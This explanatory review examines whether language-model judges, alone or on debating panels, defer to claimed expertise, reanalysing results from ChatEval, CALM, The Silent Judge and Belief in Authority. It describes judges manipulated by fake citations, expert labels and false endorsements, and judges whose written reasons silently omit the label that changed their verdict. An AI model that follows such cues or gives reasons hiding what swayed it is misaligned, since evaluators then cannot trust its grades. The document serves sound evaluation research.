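# Authority bias in multi-agent evaluation: do language-model judges defer to claimed expertise?

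## What is a panel of language-model judges, and what would count as deference?

Authority bias is the tendency to give a judgment more weight because of the rank or expertise of whoever makes it, when that rank is no evidence that the judgment is right. The idea comes from the study of people, but it now matters for software too, because developers use large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to write their own, to grade the output of other language models. Some of these graders discuss each case in a panel, and the people who set up the panel often give them names such as "Expert" or "Judge". If such a name can change the verdict while the evidence stays the same, the grade depends partly on the names given to the judges.

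### One model as a judge

An LLM judge is a language model used to score an answer or choose the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question with two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives a score from 1 to 10. Pairwise comparison picks up finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems under test. Single-answer grading needs fewer judgments, but its scores are probably less stable when the judge model changes.

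Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, write judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where a judge J takes n candidates and returns a result R, which may be a score, a ranking or a selection. These forms do not always give consistent results. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, point out that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4 and still not prefer the first when it compares the two side by side. Li, Jiang and colleagues also note that developers use these judges well beyond grading, for instance to label training data for the next model, so a judge's leanings can end up in other systems.

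The reasons for using a model as a judge are practical. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference text, but an open question has no single reference text. People can grade open answers, but they are slow and expensive. A language model can grade answers in bulk and write a reason for each verdict. Zheng and colleagues tested how well such verdicts match human ones on MT-bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions, using 58 human graders, most of them graduate students. Leaving ties out, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, agreed with a human grader on 85% of votes, while two humans agreed on 81%. With ties counted, those figures fell to 66% and 63%.

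Zheng and colleagues had already found a sign that a label alone can affect a judge's verdict. They had three models compare pairs of very similar answers in both orders. Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, gave the same verdict in both orders in 23.8% of cases and favoured the first answer in 75%. After the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, its consistency rose to 56.2% and its preference for the first answer fell to 11.2%. Part of its apparent preference for the first position was therefore a preference for the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's consistency barely changed (65.0% to 66.2%). This is not authority bias, because "Assistant A" carries no rank, but the default prompt had told the judge not to favour certain names, and the instruction evidently did not stop Claude-v1 from doing so.

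### How ChatEval turns one judge into a panel

Human grading projects often use several annotators, because a single annotator brings a single perspective. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied this practice to language models. Its system is an example of multi-agent evaluation, in which several language-model agents exchange messages before or while they give verdicts. An agent here is one copy of a model with its own role and record of the conversation. All the agents in a ChatEval panel run on the same underlying model.

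Every agent receives the same prompt template. The fixed part contains the question, the two answers, and a request to score each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. It also includes a statement that other referees have the same task and an instruction to confer with them and think critically. The variable parts are the discussion so far, a role description, and the agent's name. The roles are General Public, Critic, News Author, Psychologist and Scientist. The Critic is told to question the judgment of others, while the Scientist is described as having a strong background in the scientific method.

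By default, the agents speak in a fixed order for two rounds. The first agent starts with an empty history, and the system adds each message to the next agent's history before that agent replies. Chan and colleagues also tried having all agents speak at once, with and without an extra model that summarises each round. With ChatGPT as the underlying model, both variants reached 55% accuracy, compared with 60% for taking turns. The agents do not have to reach a consensus. The system takes the majority vote if the task asks for a choice and averages the scores if it asks for a score.

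When judges take turns, only the first verdict is independent of the rest of the panel. Every later verdict comes from a model that has read the earlier ones, so we would expect some convergence whether or not the judges have titles.

The gains over a single judge were modest. Chan and colleagues compared verdicts with human majority labels on FairEval, a set of 80 open questions, each with two answers. ChatGPT alone matched the human label on 53.8% of the questions and a two-agent ChatGPT panel on 60.0%, a difference of five questions. For GPT-4 the figures were 61.3% and 63.8%, a difference of two. When both ChatGPT agents had the same role description, the panel scored 53.8%, no better than the single judge. Chan and colleagues concluded that diverse roles are essential, though a difference of five questions is weak evidence for so strong a claim. The result still gives designers a reason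 to assign distinct roles, which easily come with titles. This comparison cannot show whether the role names or the differing instructions produced the gain.

### Where an authority cue can sit

An authority cue is any statement that a person, agent or source has expertise, rank or standing. In an evaluation, it can be attached to the answer being judged, to a fellow judge, or to an outsider who endorses one of the answers.

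A researcher can attach a cue of authority to the answer being judged, for example by presenting one of two answers as the work of a professor of medicine or by adding invented references to it. The judge sees the cue once and can check the answer itself. However, some cues resemble signs of quality. Good answers often cite sources, so a judge that rewards references may be applying a sensible rule that fails when the references are fake.

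A title on a fellow judge works differently, because both that judge and its colleagues read it. ChatEval puts each agent's name in that agent's own prompt ("You are now Critic"), and the other agents see it too, since those in the published example address each other by name. A name like "Judge" could therefore make the agent that has it more stubborn or make its colleagues more compliant. Either effect would leave the panel closer to the titled agent's opinion. Only the colleagues' compliance is deference, which means moving one's verdict towards another's because of the other's supposed standing.

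An outside endorser might appear as a line in the prompt, such as "A senior editor prefers answer 2." No model plays the editor, so an editor's stubbornness can't explain a shift in the judge's verdict. The judge sees only the editor's preference, with no reasons for it and no chance to argue. But the line contains both an opinion and a rank, and a judge might follow the opinion regardless of who held it. A fair comparison needs the same line attributed to a person of no particular standing.

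For these reasons, a result for one position is weak evidence about another. A model might ignore credentials attached to an answer it can read for itself, yet defer to a colleague with a title on a question of taste, where there is little to check. An experiment with a single judge also cannot measure how a title affects the agent that holds it, because no agent in the experiment holds one.

### What a test has to hold fixed

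Authority bias, for the purpose of testing, is a change of verdict caused by an authority cue that carries no evidence about the quality of the answer. The test follows from the definition: hold the content fixed, change only the cue, and compare verdicts. In symbols, let x be everything the judge reads apart from the cue, word for word, including any discussion. Let c be the cue, c₀ a neutral label in its place, and v the verdict that the authority favours. Then

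bias = P(J(x, c) = v) − P(J(x, c₀) = v).

A positive value means the cue moves the judge towards the authority's position, and a negative value means it moves the judge away. A count of changed verdicts would combine both effects and include noise, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. Researchers usually limit this noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero.

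c₀ should be chosen carefully because, after the "Assistant A" result, we can't safely assume that swapping one name for another is harmless, even when neither has any rank. The best choice is a name that carries no standing but is as new to the conversation, and as distinct from the other agents' names, as the name it is compared with.

Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to ChatEval in *Belief in Authority*. They changed the role name but kept the rest of the role description, so their Judge, like ChatEval's General Public, is "interested in the story and looking for updates on the investigation". In a second experiment, they also fixed the conversation by taking a discussion between two untitled agents and renaming one of them. They measure authority bias as a rise in agreement between the two agents after the first turn, which is looser than the definition above.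 Two agents without titles can also come to agree, so a rise counts as authority bias only to the extent that it exceeds the rise in an untitled control.

Persuasion by argument is one of several other things that can change a verdict and look like deference. Chan and colleagues print a discussion between agents of equal rank about two answers on coping with stress. Alice prefers the second answer for its detail. Bob agrees at first, then argues that a short answer may suit someone who feels overwhelmed, and the panel ends on a tie, which was also the human verdict. Argument can also mislead a judge. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics problems, showing the answers in both orders, and found that it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The figure fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had written beforehand, without seeing the answers. So GPT-4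 could often solve the problem alone, but was misled by the text it was shown, even though no title was attached. It is therefore important to fix the wording of messages when testing for deference, because an agent named "Expert" may write more convincing ones.

A judge may also change its verdict to follow a majority. In a panel of three, two agents with the same wrong verdict may sway the third because they outnumber it, whatever their names. To separate the effect of number from that of rank, a researcher has to vary one while keeping the other constant, or use only two agents, so that neither can face a majority.

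Deference to expertise can also be confused with language models' habit of siding with the person who is asking. Choi and colleagues mention earlier work that used prompts such as "I am an expert". If the user makes that claim and also states a preference, a shift towards that preference could reflect deference to expertise or just agreement with the user. Attributing the same claim to a third party would help to tell the two apart.

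The definition excludes track records, which are statements of how often a source has been right on similar questions. They are excluded because they are evidence, and following them can be rational.

### Three kinds of authority

The role names "Expert" and "Judge" suggest different reasons for going along with somebody. In 1959, the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven proposed five types of power, based on what the influenced person believes or feels about the influencer. Choi and colleagues took three of these types and chose three role names for each.

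Legitimate power rests on a position. People comply because they accept that whoever holds it has the right to decide, as the parties to a lawsuit accept a judge's ruling even when they think it is wrong. Choi and colleagues used the role names Judge, Foreman and Management for this type. Referent power rests on admiration, as when someone follows a mentor they respect and want to be like. The role names for this type are Supervisor, Leader and Mentor. Expert power rests on a belief in someone's superior knowledge, as when a client takes an attorney's advice on a contract that the client cannot assess. The role names for this type are Specialist, Expert and Attorney.

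The mapping from types to names is loose. A supervisor holds a formal position and could also be classed under legitimate power, and a judge presumably has some legal expertise. A more serious problem is that the types describe a relation between people, which a one-word role name does not create, since an agent named "Mentor" has not mentored anyone. If names within a group have similar effects and the groups differ, that is some support for the classification. If "Judge" and "Foreman" have different effects, it may be better to discuss the effects of individual words.

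### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to measure how closely two agents agree is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which they give the same verdict. Choi and colleagues derive each verdict from an agent's scores out of 10 for the two answers. The answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores count as a tie, which they call "neutral". They compare the General Public agent's verdict at turns 1, 4, 8 and 12 with the titled agent's verdict at turn 2, which they use as a fixed reference. The rate at turn 12 therefore measures agreement with the titled agent's turn-2 verdict, even if that agent has since changed its verdict.

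Agents can also agree by luck, especially if both favour the same verdict most of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

To get the expected agreement, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out, one multiplies the two raters' shares for each category and adds up the products. Suppose agents A and B judge 100 pairs of answers:

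| | B: answer 1 | B: answer 2 | B: tie | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: answer 1 | 35 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| A: answer 2 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| A: tie | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| B's total | 45 | 30 | 25 | 100 |

The diagonal shows the cases where they agree, 35 + 20 + 10 = 65, so the observed agreement is 0.65. The expected agreement is 0.50 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.365. That gives κ = 0.285 / 0.635, or about 0.45. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

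A higher agreement rate can come with a lower κ. Suppose each agent chooses answer 1 in 90 of 100 cases and answer 2 in the other 10. If both choose answer 1 in 82 cases and both choose answer 2 in 2 cases, they agree 84% of the time. Chance alone would give 82% agreement, so κ is about 0.11.

The extreme case is an agent that always gives the same verdict. Say B declares a tie on every question. B's share for ties is 1 and its other shares are 0, so the sum for expected agreement shrinks to A's share of ties. The observed agreement is also A's share of ties, because the two agree exactly when A declares one. The numerator is therefore zero, and so is κ, whether A declares a tie in 20 cases or in 95. (If A does so in all 100, the formula gives zero divided by zero and κ has no value.)

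This happens in the GPT-4o results that Choi and colleagues published, which are split by whether the titled agent's verdict at turn 2 was a tie. In the tie group that verdict is always a tie, so κ is 0.00 in every cell of their tables, even though the agreement rate in the same cells ranges from 0% to 96.8%. Those zeros result from the sorting and are not evidence for or against influence.

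## Does a single judge prefer an answer that is said to come from an expert?

The simplest way to look for authority bias is to test a single judge with no discussion. Researchers have counted quite different things as authority. Some added invented references to an answer, some told the judge that an expert wrote it, and some quoted an expert who endorsed it.

### Invented references

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built CALM, a framework that tests LLM judges for twelve kinds of bias by altering the material and asking for the verdict again. Its judges date from 2024, so its figures are now mostly of historical interest, but later studies borrowed much of its design. To test for authority bias, they took 150 questions, each with two answers, from public preference datasets. They had GPT-4-Turbo invent a book citation, a web address or a quotation from a famous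 person, and added it to one of the answers, which in their worked examples is the weaker one. One such answer cites page 143 of a nonexistent textbook to support the claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8. The method comes from an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which, according to Ye and colleagues, had shown that fabricated citations could disrupt a judge's accuracy.

They measured the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the reference is added. Because verdicts can vary randomly at a temperature of 0.7, they also ran the unaltered prompt twice and recorded how often the two verdicts matched, which they call the consistency rate. The difference between the two rates is a rough estimate of the reference's effect.

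| Judge | Same verdict, unaltered prompt | Same verdict, fake reference added | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

The consistency rate matters most for GPT-4-Turbo, which changed about 15% of its verdicts after the fake reference and about 14% with no reference. With only 150 questions, a gap of a few points could be due to chance for any of these models. The form of the reference mattered somewhat. All six judges changed the fewest verdicts when it was a web address. The difference was largest for GLM-4, which kept 86.6% of its verdicts with a web address and 75.8% with a quotation.

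The robustness rate doesn't show which way verdicts changed, so it is hard to read as a measure of authority bias. It's also unclear how many of the changes were due to authority. In another CALM test, Ye and colleagues told the judge something irrelevant about one of the assistants, such as that it loves eating pasta. GPT-4o kept 79.0% of its verdicts after such remarks, almost exactly the figure for fake references. For four of the other judges, the two rates were within about five points of each other, while GPT-4-Turbo kept far fewer of its verdicts after the irrelevant remark (72.9%) than after the reference. The comparison is rough, because the two tests used different numbers of questions and put the added text in different places. Still, it seems possible that much of what CALM records as authority bias is a reaction to extra text of any kind.

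### An expert label that changes sides

Moving the same label from one answer to the other shows whether a judge favours the labelled answer. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) did this in *The Silent Judge* with 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions and long explanatory answers, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. People wrote all of these texts. The judges were GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, both at temperature zero.

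Each prompt contained the two texts and a sentence about the origin of each, such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field." The other labels were a human author, a large language model and an unknown source. In one run, every first text had one label and every second text had the other. The researchers then swapped the labels and ran the same 100 pairs again. Because the texts kept their places, a constant preference for the first position does not affect the comparison.

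On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 62% of cases when that answer had the expert label and the second was labelled as coming from an unknown source. With the labels reversed, it chose the first answer in 44% of cases, a shift of 18 points towards the answer with the expert label. When the labels were "human author" and "unknown source", the rates were 54% and 47%, a shift of 7 points. Marioriyad and colleagues did not test the expert label on Gemini or on the stories, so the study's evidence on expertise comes from one model and 100 pairs of Reddit answers.

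How much could chance explain? If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the 18-point shift is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 100) ≈ 0.069,

or about 7 points. The shift is 2.6 times that, with a 95% interval from roughly 4 to 32 points. An effect of some kind is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain. The 7-point shift for a human author is only one standard error from zero and is weak evidence of anything. Both runs used the same 100 pairs, so a paired test would be sharper, but it needs the number of verdicts that changed in each direction and the published tables contain only the overall rates. Those rates also hide some of the movement. If 25 verdicts moved towards the expert label and 7 moved away from it, the reported shift would still be 18.

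Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges rank sources in the order expert, human, language model, unknown. The order of the last three has some support. All twelve comparisons without the expert label shifted in the predicted direction, by 3 to 22 points, although they reuse the same texts and so are not independent. The evidence for ranking experts above humans is much weaker. No run compared an expert with an ordinary human author, so the claim rests on the difference between the 18-point and 7-point shifts, which is 11 points with a standard error of about 10. The missing comparison matters most for the question of authority, because an ordinary human author is the natural neutral label to compare with a human expert.

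"Unknown source" is a poor neutral label because a judge may mark an answer down for having no known source, which would produce the same shift even if the judge placed no trust in expertise. The prompt also says the expert's answer "was written" but the unknown source's answer "was generated", which suggests that a machine produced it. The published tables include no run without labels, so we can't tell how much of the 18 points comes from favoring the expert's answer and how much from marking down the other.

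GPT-4o reacted more strongly to date labels, which have nothing to do with rank. On the same ELI5 pairs, it chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled as being from 2025 and the other from 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. This 30-point shift suggests that GPT-4o was sensitive to labels in general, not only to claims of expertise.

A judge has much less reason to trust an expert label in automated grading than a reader has in everyday life. Experts answer technical questions better than most people, so a reader who can't check an answer might sensibly lean towards theirs. In automated grading, however, the judge is asked to assess the text, and anyone who submits an answer can claim to be an expert. The label carried no information in this experiment because each answer received both labels in turn, although the judge had no way of knowing that.

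### Do the judge's reasons mention the label?

Each judge in *The Silent Judge* had to give a short reason for its choice. Marioriyad and colleagues found no mention of the label in these reasons, in any condition. Their tables cover 34 runs of 100 pairs each, or about 3,400 reasons. The judges wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

At least 18 of 100 verdicts changed between the two expert runs, but nothing in the judge's stated reasons shows this. The omission is partly excusable, because the judge had to explain why the chosen response was better, which invites remarks about the text. In many cases the judge would also presumably have chosen the same answer without any label, so it had no influence to disclose.

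Ye and colleagues had taken the opposite view, calling authority bias an explicit bias, meaning that the judge openly favours the answer with a citation. The example they print doesn't really support this. GPT-3.5-Turbo first preferred the more detailed of two answers on trends in extreme poverty. After the researchers added an invented web address to the other answer, it switched and praised that answer for its World Bank statistics, which had been there before the address was added. The judge didn't mention the web address in its reason, so the example seems much more like the silent pattern.

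Models can spot such cues when asked. Ye and colleagues prompted GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for bias in judging material, and each correctly identified authority bias in 84% of cases. *The Silent Judge* used different judges, but the result suggests that a judge may register a label without mentioning it. A developer who checks for authority bias by reading a judge's reasons could easily miss it. Swapping the labels and running the judge again is a better check.

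### Expert and novice comments in code

Judging explanations and stories is partly a matter of taste, so a judge with no strong view of the text may fall back on the label, whereas a computer program either solves the task or doesn't. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five programming languages, all submitted by people to a beginners' contest. They replaced the existing comments with a single one-line comment at the top, which has no effect on what a program does, and asked six LLM judges whether each program was correct.

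The expert comments came from a list of ten, including "A recognized authority wrote this, guaranteeing the correctness of the approach." The novice comments came from a similar list, including "A beginner wrote this snippet, and it may be prone to significant errors." In another condition, the comment was just "correct code". The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of programs that the judge accepted as correct, averaged over the five languages and over correct and incorrect programs.

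| Judge | Expert comment | Novice comment | "Correct code" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2 | −6 | +9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +1 | −10 | +10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1 | −4 | +9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1 | −9 | +17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −2 | −1 | +25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1 | −4 | +29 |

Each of these averages covers 2,000 programs, so its standard error is about 1.5 points or less. The expert effects are therefore hard to distinguish from zero, and for two judges they are in the opposite direction from what authority bias would predict. Breaking the results down by subgroup does not change this much. GPT-4o's largest shift was on incorrect Java programs, where its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 59.0% after an expert comment.

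All ten expert comments promise a correct result as well as naming an expert, so they make roughly the same claim as the "correct code" comment, which worked so well on its own. Yet with an expert attached, the claim had almost no effect. Perhaps the models treat a bare "correct code" as a note from someone who has already graded the program, and a master programmer's guarantee as advertising, but Moon and colleagues did not test this. Whatever the reason, their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models simply trust experts.

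All the judges except Llama 3.1 70B took the novice comments more seriously. Moon and colleagues call this authority bias in reverse, but all ten of these comments also warn that the code may be wrong, so a judge that becomes stricter could be reacting to the warning rather than to the author's inexperience. A comment that gave only the author's level of experience would separate the two explanations, and would also make the test of the expert comments cleaner.

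Mathematical solutions can also be checked line by line. In a study of persuasion in mathematics grading, claiming that an expert had approved a wrong solution usually raised its score by a few per cent.

### An expert who backs the wrong answer

All the judges so far are general-purpose chat models. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, might be less swayed by a claim of expertise. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compares two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller R1-70b, with three models not trained to reason in this way, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. R1-70b is built on Llama 3.3, and R1 and V3 belong to the same family, so the comparison comes fairly close to isolating the effect of reasoning.

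Wang and colleagues added statements that lent authority to the wrong answer. In a sample they wrote for another part of the study, a renowned Harvard chemist endorses the wrong element for the symbol Na. Such a statement is closer to an outside endorsement than to a label of authorship. They used four datasets of paired answers, where the judge must choose the answer people preferred, and four sets of exam questions with ten options each.

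On the paired answers, the false endorsement did not clearly lower accuracy. Averaged over the five models, accuracy changed by +8, +2, −1 and −1 points on the four datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that the citation may have led the models to check the answers more thoroughly, which would account for the gain of 8. But that gain may instead come from an unusually low starting point. Without any cue, the five models averaged 66% on that dataset in the authority experiment, but 69%, 73% and 75% in the paper's other three experiments. The 74% they reached with the endorsement is within the range of those three.

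On the exam questions, by contrast, average accuracy fell by 14 points in mathematics, 16 in chemistry, 17 in history and 11 in psychology. These drops are harder to attribute to a shifting baseline, because in every subject the average with the endorsement was lower than the cue-free averages from all four experiments, though only slightly in psychology.

The reasoning models were not consistently sturdier than the models without reasoning training. Averaged over the four subjects, the reasoning model R1 lost about 11 points and its relative V3 lost about 22, but the reasoning model R1-70b lost about 20 points and its relative Llama 3.3 lost about 14. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, lost the least, between 6 and 7 points.

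Wang and colleagues propose that reasoning models defer to authority when they lack confidence. They base this on R1's written reasoning for a chemistry question, in which the model reached the correct answer and then switched to the cited one. Some of the accuracy results fit this explanation. R1 answered 94% of the mathematics questions correctly without a cue and lost 3 points with one, whereas in history it started at 69% and lost 17. GPT-4o lost 10 and 15 points in mathematics and chemistry, where it began at 53%, and almost nothing in the two subjects where it began at 74% and 80%. R1-70b's results do not fit, since it lost 2 points in chemistry, its worst subject, and 26 in psychology, its best.

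Wang and colleagues also ran a separate experiment, close to a control for rank, in which they attributed the wrong answer to a majority of people instead of an authority. The average change was between 0 and −4 points on the exam questions, but the average loss was 17 to 38 points on the paired answers. The models seem to have followed experts on matters of fact and crowds on matters of preference, which might be reasonable if the claims were honest. This suggests that the kind of source mattered and that the models did not just copy whichever answer the prompt put forward. However, the two kinds of statement may have differed in other ways, and the experiment did not test an endorsement from one ordinary person. Experiments with endorsers of different rank come closer to that comparison.

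These exam questions also differ from the work of a judge. A model that picks one of ten options is answering the question itself, with a false hint in the prompt, rather than judging someone else's answer. The part of the study that resembles ordinary judging is the choice between two written answers, and false authority had no clear effect there.

### Newer judges

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested three judges on code: the small open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and a closed GPT model. Each judge reads a good and a bad solution, in both orders, with a short note about each. In the authority condition, the notes describe one solution as following "a standard expert handbook" and the other as taking a "non-canonical approach". Zhao and colleagues report that authority notes, like several other kinds, produced large, systematic gaps in the two Qwen judges'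 accuracy. The notes often raised accuracy when they favoured the correct solution and sharply lowered it when they favoured the wrong one.

These notes are very different from a bare title. They both recommend one solution and disparage the other, and saying that a solution agrees with a handbook describes the solution more than its author. Other kinds of notes could affect a judge as much. The GPT judge's largest change in accuracy, from 77.5% to 62.5% on a test-writing task, came from the distraction condition, where the notes concern formatting and trivia.

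The figures for authority cues in CALM, *The Silent Judge* and the studies by Moon and Wang all come from models released in 2024 and 2025. They do not show how a frontier model of 2026 treats an answer attributed to an expert, and judges of the same generation differ too much for a safe guess. Testing one on only 500 pairs, with the labels "human expert" and "human author" swapped between the answers, would reduce the standard error to about 3 points and supply the neutral label that the earlier experiment lacked.

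## What happens when one judge on a panel is called an expert?

In the single-judge experiments, the expert was only a label or a line in the prompt. On a panel, the expert is a judge that reads the other judge's arguments and replies to them. Choi and colleagues studied this situation in *Belief in Authority*, released in January 2026, which they describe as the first systematic analysis of its kind. The version published that July in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* has the same main conclusions.

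ChatDev and MetaGPT, in which language-model agents write software together, already had roles such as chief technology officer and product manager, and other systems had supervisors and postdocs. According to Choi and colleagues, the developers of these systems reported that such roles improved performance but paid little attention to whether the rank itself biased the other agents. Earlier studies of authority bias had mostly inserted a phrase into a prompt and recorded a single answer, so they could not show how an effect develops over a conversation.

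### Two agents and one changed name

Each panel in the study has two agents. The first to speak has the ordinary ChatEval name General Public, and the second has one of the nine titles. They alternate for 12 turns, six each. Choi and colleagues ran every title with each of two models on 80 items from FairEval and 60 from Topical-Chat, a set of conversations, for a total of about 2,500 panel discussions.

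With two agents and the default two rounds, a ChatEval discussion ends after four messages, so turn 4 is the closest match to an ordinary ChatEval panel. Turns 8 and 12 show what happens if the agents keep talking. Chan and colleagues saw no clear gain in accuracy from longer discussions.

The two agents' prompts differ only in the name, so the Expert has no stated field of expertise and General Public has no instruction to respect it. Any effect has to come from the name alone, which makes the test strict. This may also make the effect smaller than in a working system, where the role description often states the expertise, as it does for ChatEval's Scientist.

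Choi and colleagues tried GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, QwQ, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mixtral. They chose GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model from the study of false endorsements, because only these two got through every 12-turn discussion without repeating themselves. They ran both at temperature zero.

### Why the tasks have no fixed answer

Choi and colleagues chose tasks that seldom have a definite correct answer, so that the agents would be less likely to converge because one answer was correct. If the agents were checking a sum, for example, General Public might switch to the Expert's answer because of the Expert's title or because the answer was right, and the agreement rate would be the same either way.

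FairEval has 80 questions on common sense, counterfactuals, coding and other topics, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023. In Topical-Chat, the judge compares two replies to the same conversation. The dataset has replies from six systems for each conversation, and Choi and colleagues do not explain how they chose the two.

People find such comparisons hard. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), the paper behind FairEval, reports that three of its authors independently judged all 80 pairs, spending about three minutes on each, and took the majority verdict as the result. Chan and colleagues report that individual annotators matched that majority 68.8% to 76.3% of the time, with an average of 71.7%. These rates overstate how well the annotators agreed with one another, because each annotator's own vote helped form the majority.

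Open tasks don't remove the problem entirely. One of two answers to a coding question may work better, and an agent may switch to it after hearing a good argument. Using open tasks also limits what the study can show about quality. Choi and colleagues report how much the two agents agree but don't compare their verdicts with FairEval's human labels. A title that raised agreement could have improved the panel's verdicts, made them worse, or left their quality unchanged.

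### Agreement with a fixed verdict

The researchers measure the share of items on which General Public's verdict matches the titled agent's turn 2 verdict, and they count a rise in that share after turn 1 as authority bias. They keep the scores behind these verdicts out of the conversation, so neither agent sees the other's scores or its own earlier ones.

Even the turn-1 rate does not compare two independent opinions, because the titled agent has read General Public's opening message by the time it gives its verdict at turn 2. General Public has read nothing from the titled agent at turn 1.

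With GPT-4o on FairEval and the title "Expert", the agreement rate rises from 70.0% at turn 1 (56 of 80 questions) to 76.3% at turn 4 (61 questions). It is 75.0% at turn 8 (60 questions) and 76.3% again at turn 12 (61 questions). Cohen's kappa at the same four turns is 0.49, 0.58, 0.56 and 0.58. By the study's definition, this net gain of five questions is authority bias. All of it occurs by turn 4, with no further net gain over the next eight messages.

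### Results of the free discussions

In the first experiment, the agents write their own messages. The table shows the percentage agreement rate at turns 1 and 4. The first three titles stand for legitimate power, the next three for referent power, and the last three for expert power.

| Title | GPT-4o, FairEval | GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | DeepSeek R1, FairEval | DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
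| Judge | 86.3 → 85.0 | 58.3 → 65.0 | 85.0 → 93.8 | 83.3 → 96.7 |
| Foreman | 66.3 → 70.0 | 46.7 → 61.7 | 80.0 → 90.0 | 90.0 → 100 |
| Management | 68.8 → 71.3 | 50.0 → 58.3 | 78.1 → 90.6 | 90.0 → 98.3 |
| Supervisor | 66.3 → 76.3 | 50.0 → 68.3 | 82.5 → 93.8 | 91.7 → 100 |
| Leader | 62.5 → 68.8 | 46.7 → 65.0 | 81.3 → 96.3 | 85.0 → 98.3 |
| Mentor | 62.5 → 71.3 | 38.3 → 56.7 | 81.3 → 90.0 | 90.0 → 96.7 |
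| Specialist | 63.8 → 71.3 | 46.7 → 58.3 | 81.3 → 96.3 | 93.3 → 100 |
| Expert | 70.0 → 76.3 | 50.0 → 63.3 | 82.5 → 92.5 | 91.7 → 100 |
| Attorney | 60.0 → 70.0 | 38.3 → 56.7 | 85.0 → 91.3 | 90.0 → 100 |

Agreement rose between turn 1 and turn 4 in 35 of the 36 cases, though Choi and colleagues write that it rose under all conditions. The exception is GPT-4o's Judge on FairEval, where agreement began at 86.3% and was slightly lower at every later turn.

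DeepSeek R1's agents agreed with each other far more than GPT-4o's did. On Topical-Chat, General Public reached 100% agreement at some point with six of the nine titles, including all three expert ones. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that DeepSeek R1 is more susceptible to authority. However, its agents were already much closer together at turn 1, before General Public had seen any message from the other agent. They suggest that this may also reflect a built-in sensitivity to authority, but it could instead mean that two copies of DeepSeek R1 tend to give the same judgment.

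The power types differ most clearly with GPT-4o. On FairEval, Choi and colleagues report an average rise from turn 1 to turn 4 of 2.8 points for the legitimate titles, 7.5 for the referent titles and 7.2 for the expert titles. Averages calculated from the rates in the table are 1.6, 8.4 and 7.9, which leaves the order unchanged. The legitimate titles also have the smallest average rise on Topical-Chat. The researchers write that the pattern holds for DeepSeek R1 too, but it is hard to see in that model's rates, and on Topical-Chat the legitimate titles had the largest average rise.

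They base their explanation on research with people, citing a 1993 meta-analysis by Carson, Carson and Roe on how the types of power differ. They suggest that evaluation calls for knowledge and reliability, so an expert or a trusted mentor may seem more persuasive than someone who merely holds an office. They offer this as a possibility and ask for further research, but in their conclusion they state more boldly that the results mirror human psychology.

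Agreement mostly didn't keep rising as the discussion went on, as it should have if a title exerted steady pressure. Between turn 4 and turn 12, none of DeepSeek R1's rates moved by more than 5 points, while GPT-4o's moved by up to about 8 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. Choi and colleagues suspected that the irregular movements came from new arguments in the conversation rather than from the titles, so they ran a second experiment with the wording fixed.

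### When the titled agent declares a tie

GPT-4o's agents agreed much less than DeepSeek R1's, possibly because they declared more ties. At turn 2, GPT-4o's titled agents declared a tie on 12% to 45% of items, depending on the title and the dataset, while DeepSeek R1's did so on 6% at most. On FairEval, GPT-4o declared the fewest ties when its title was Judge (12%, against 24% to 30% for the other titles).

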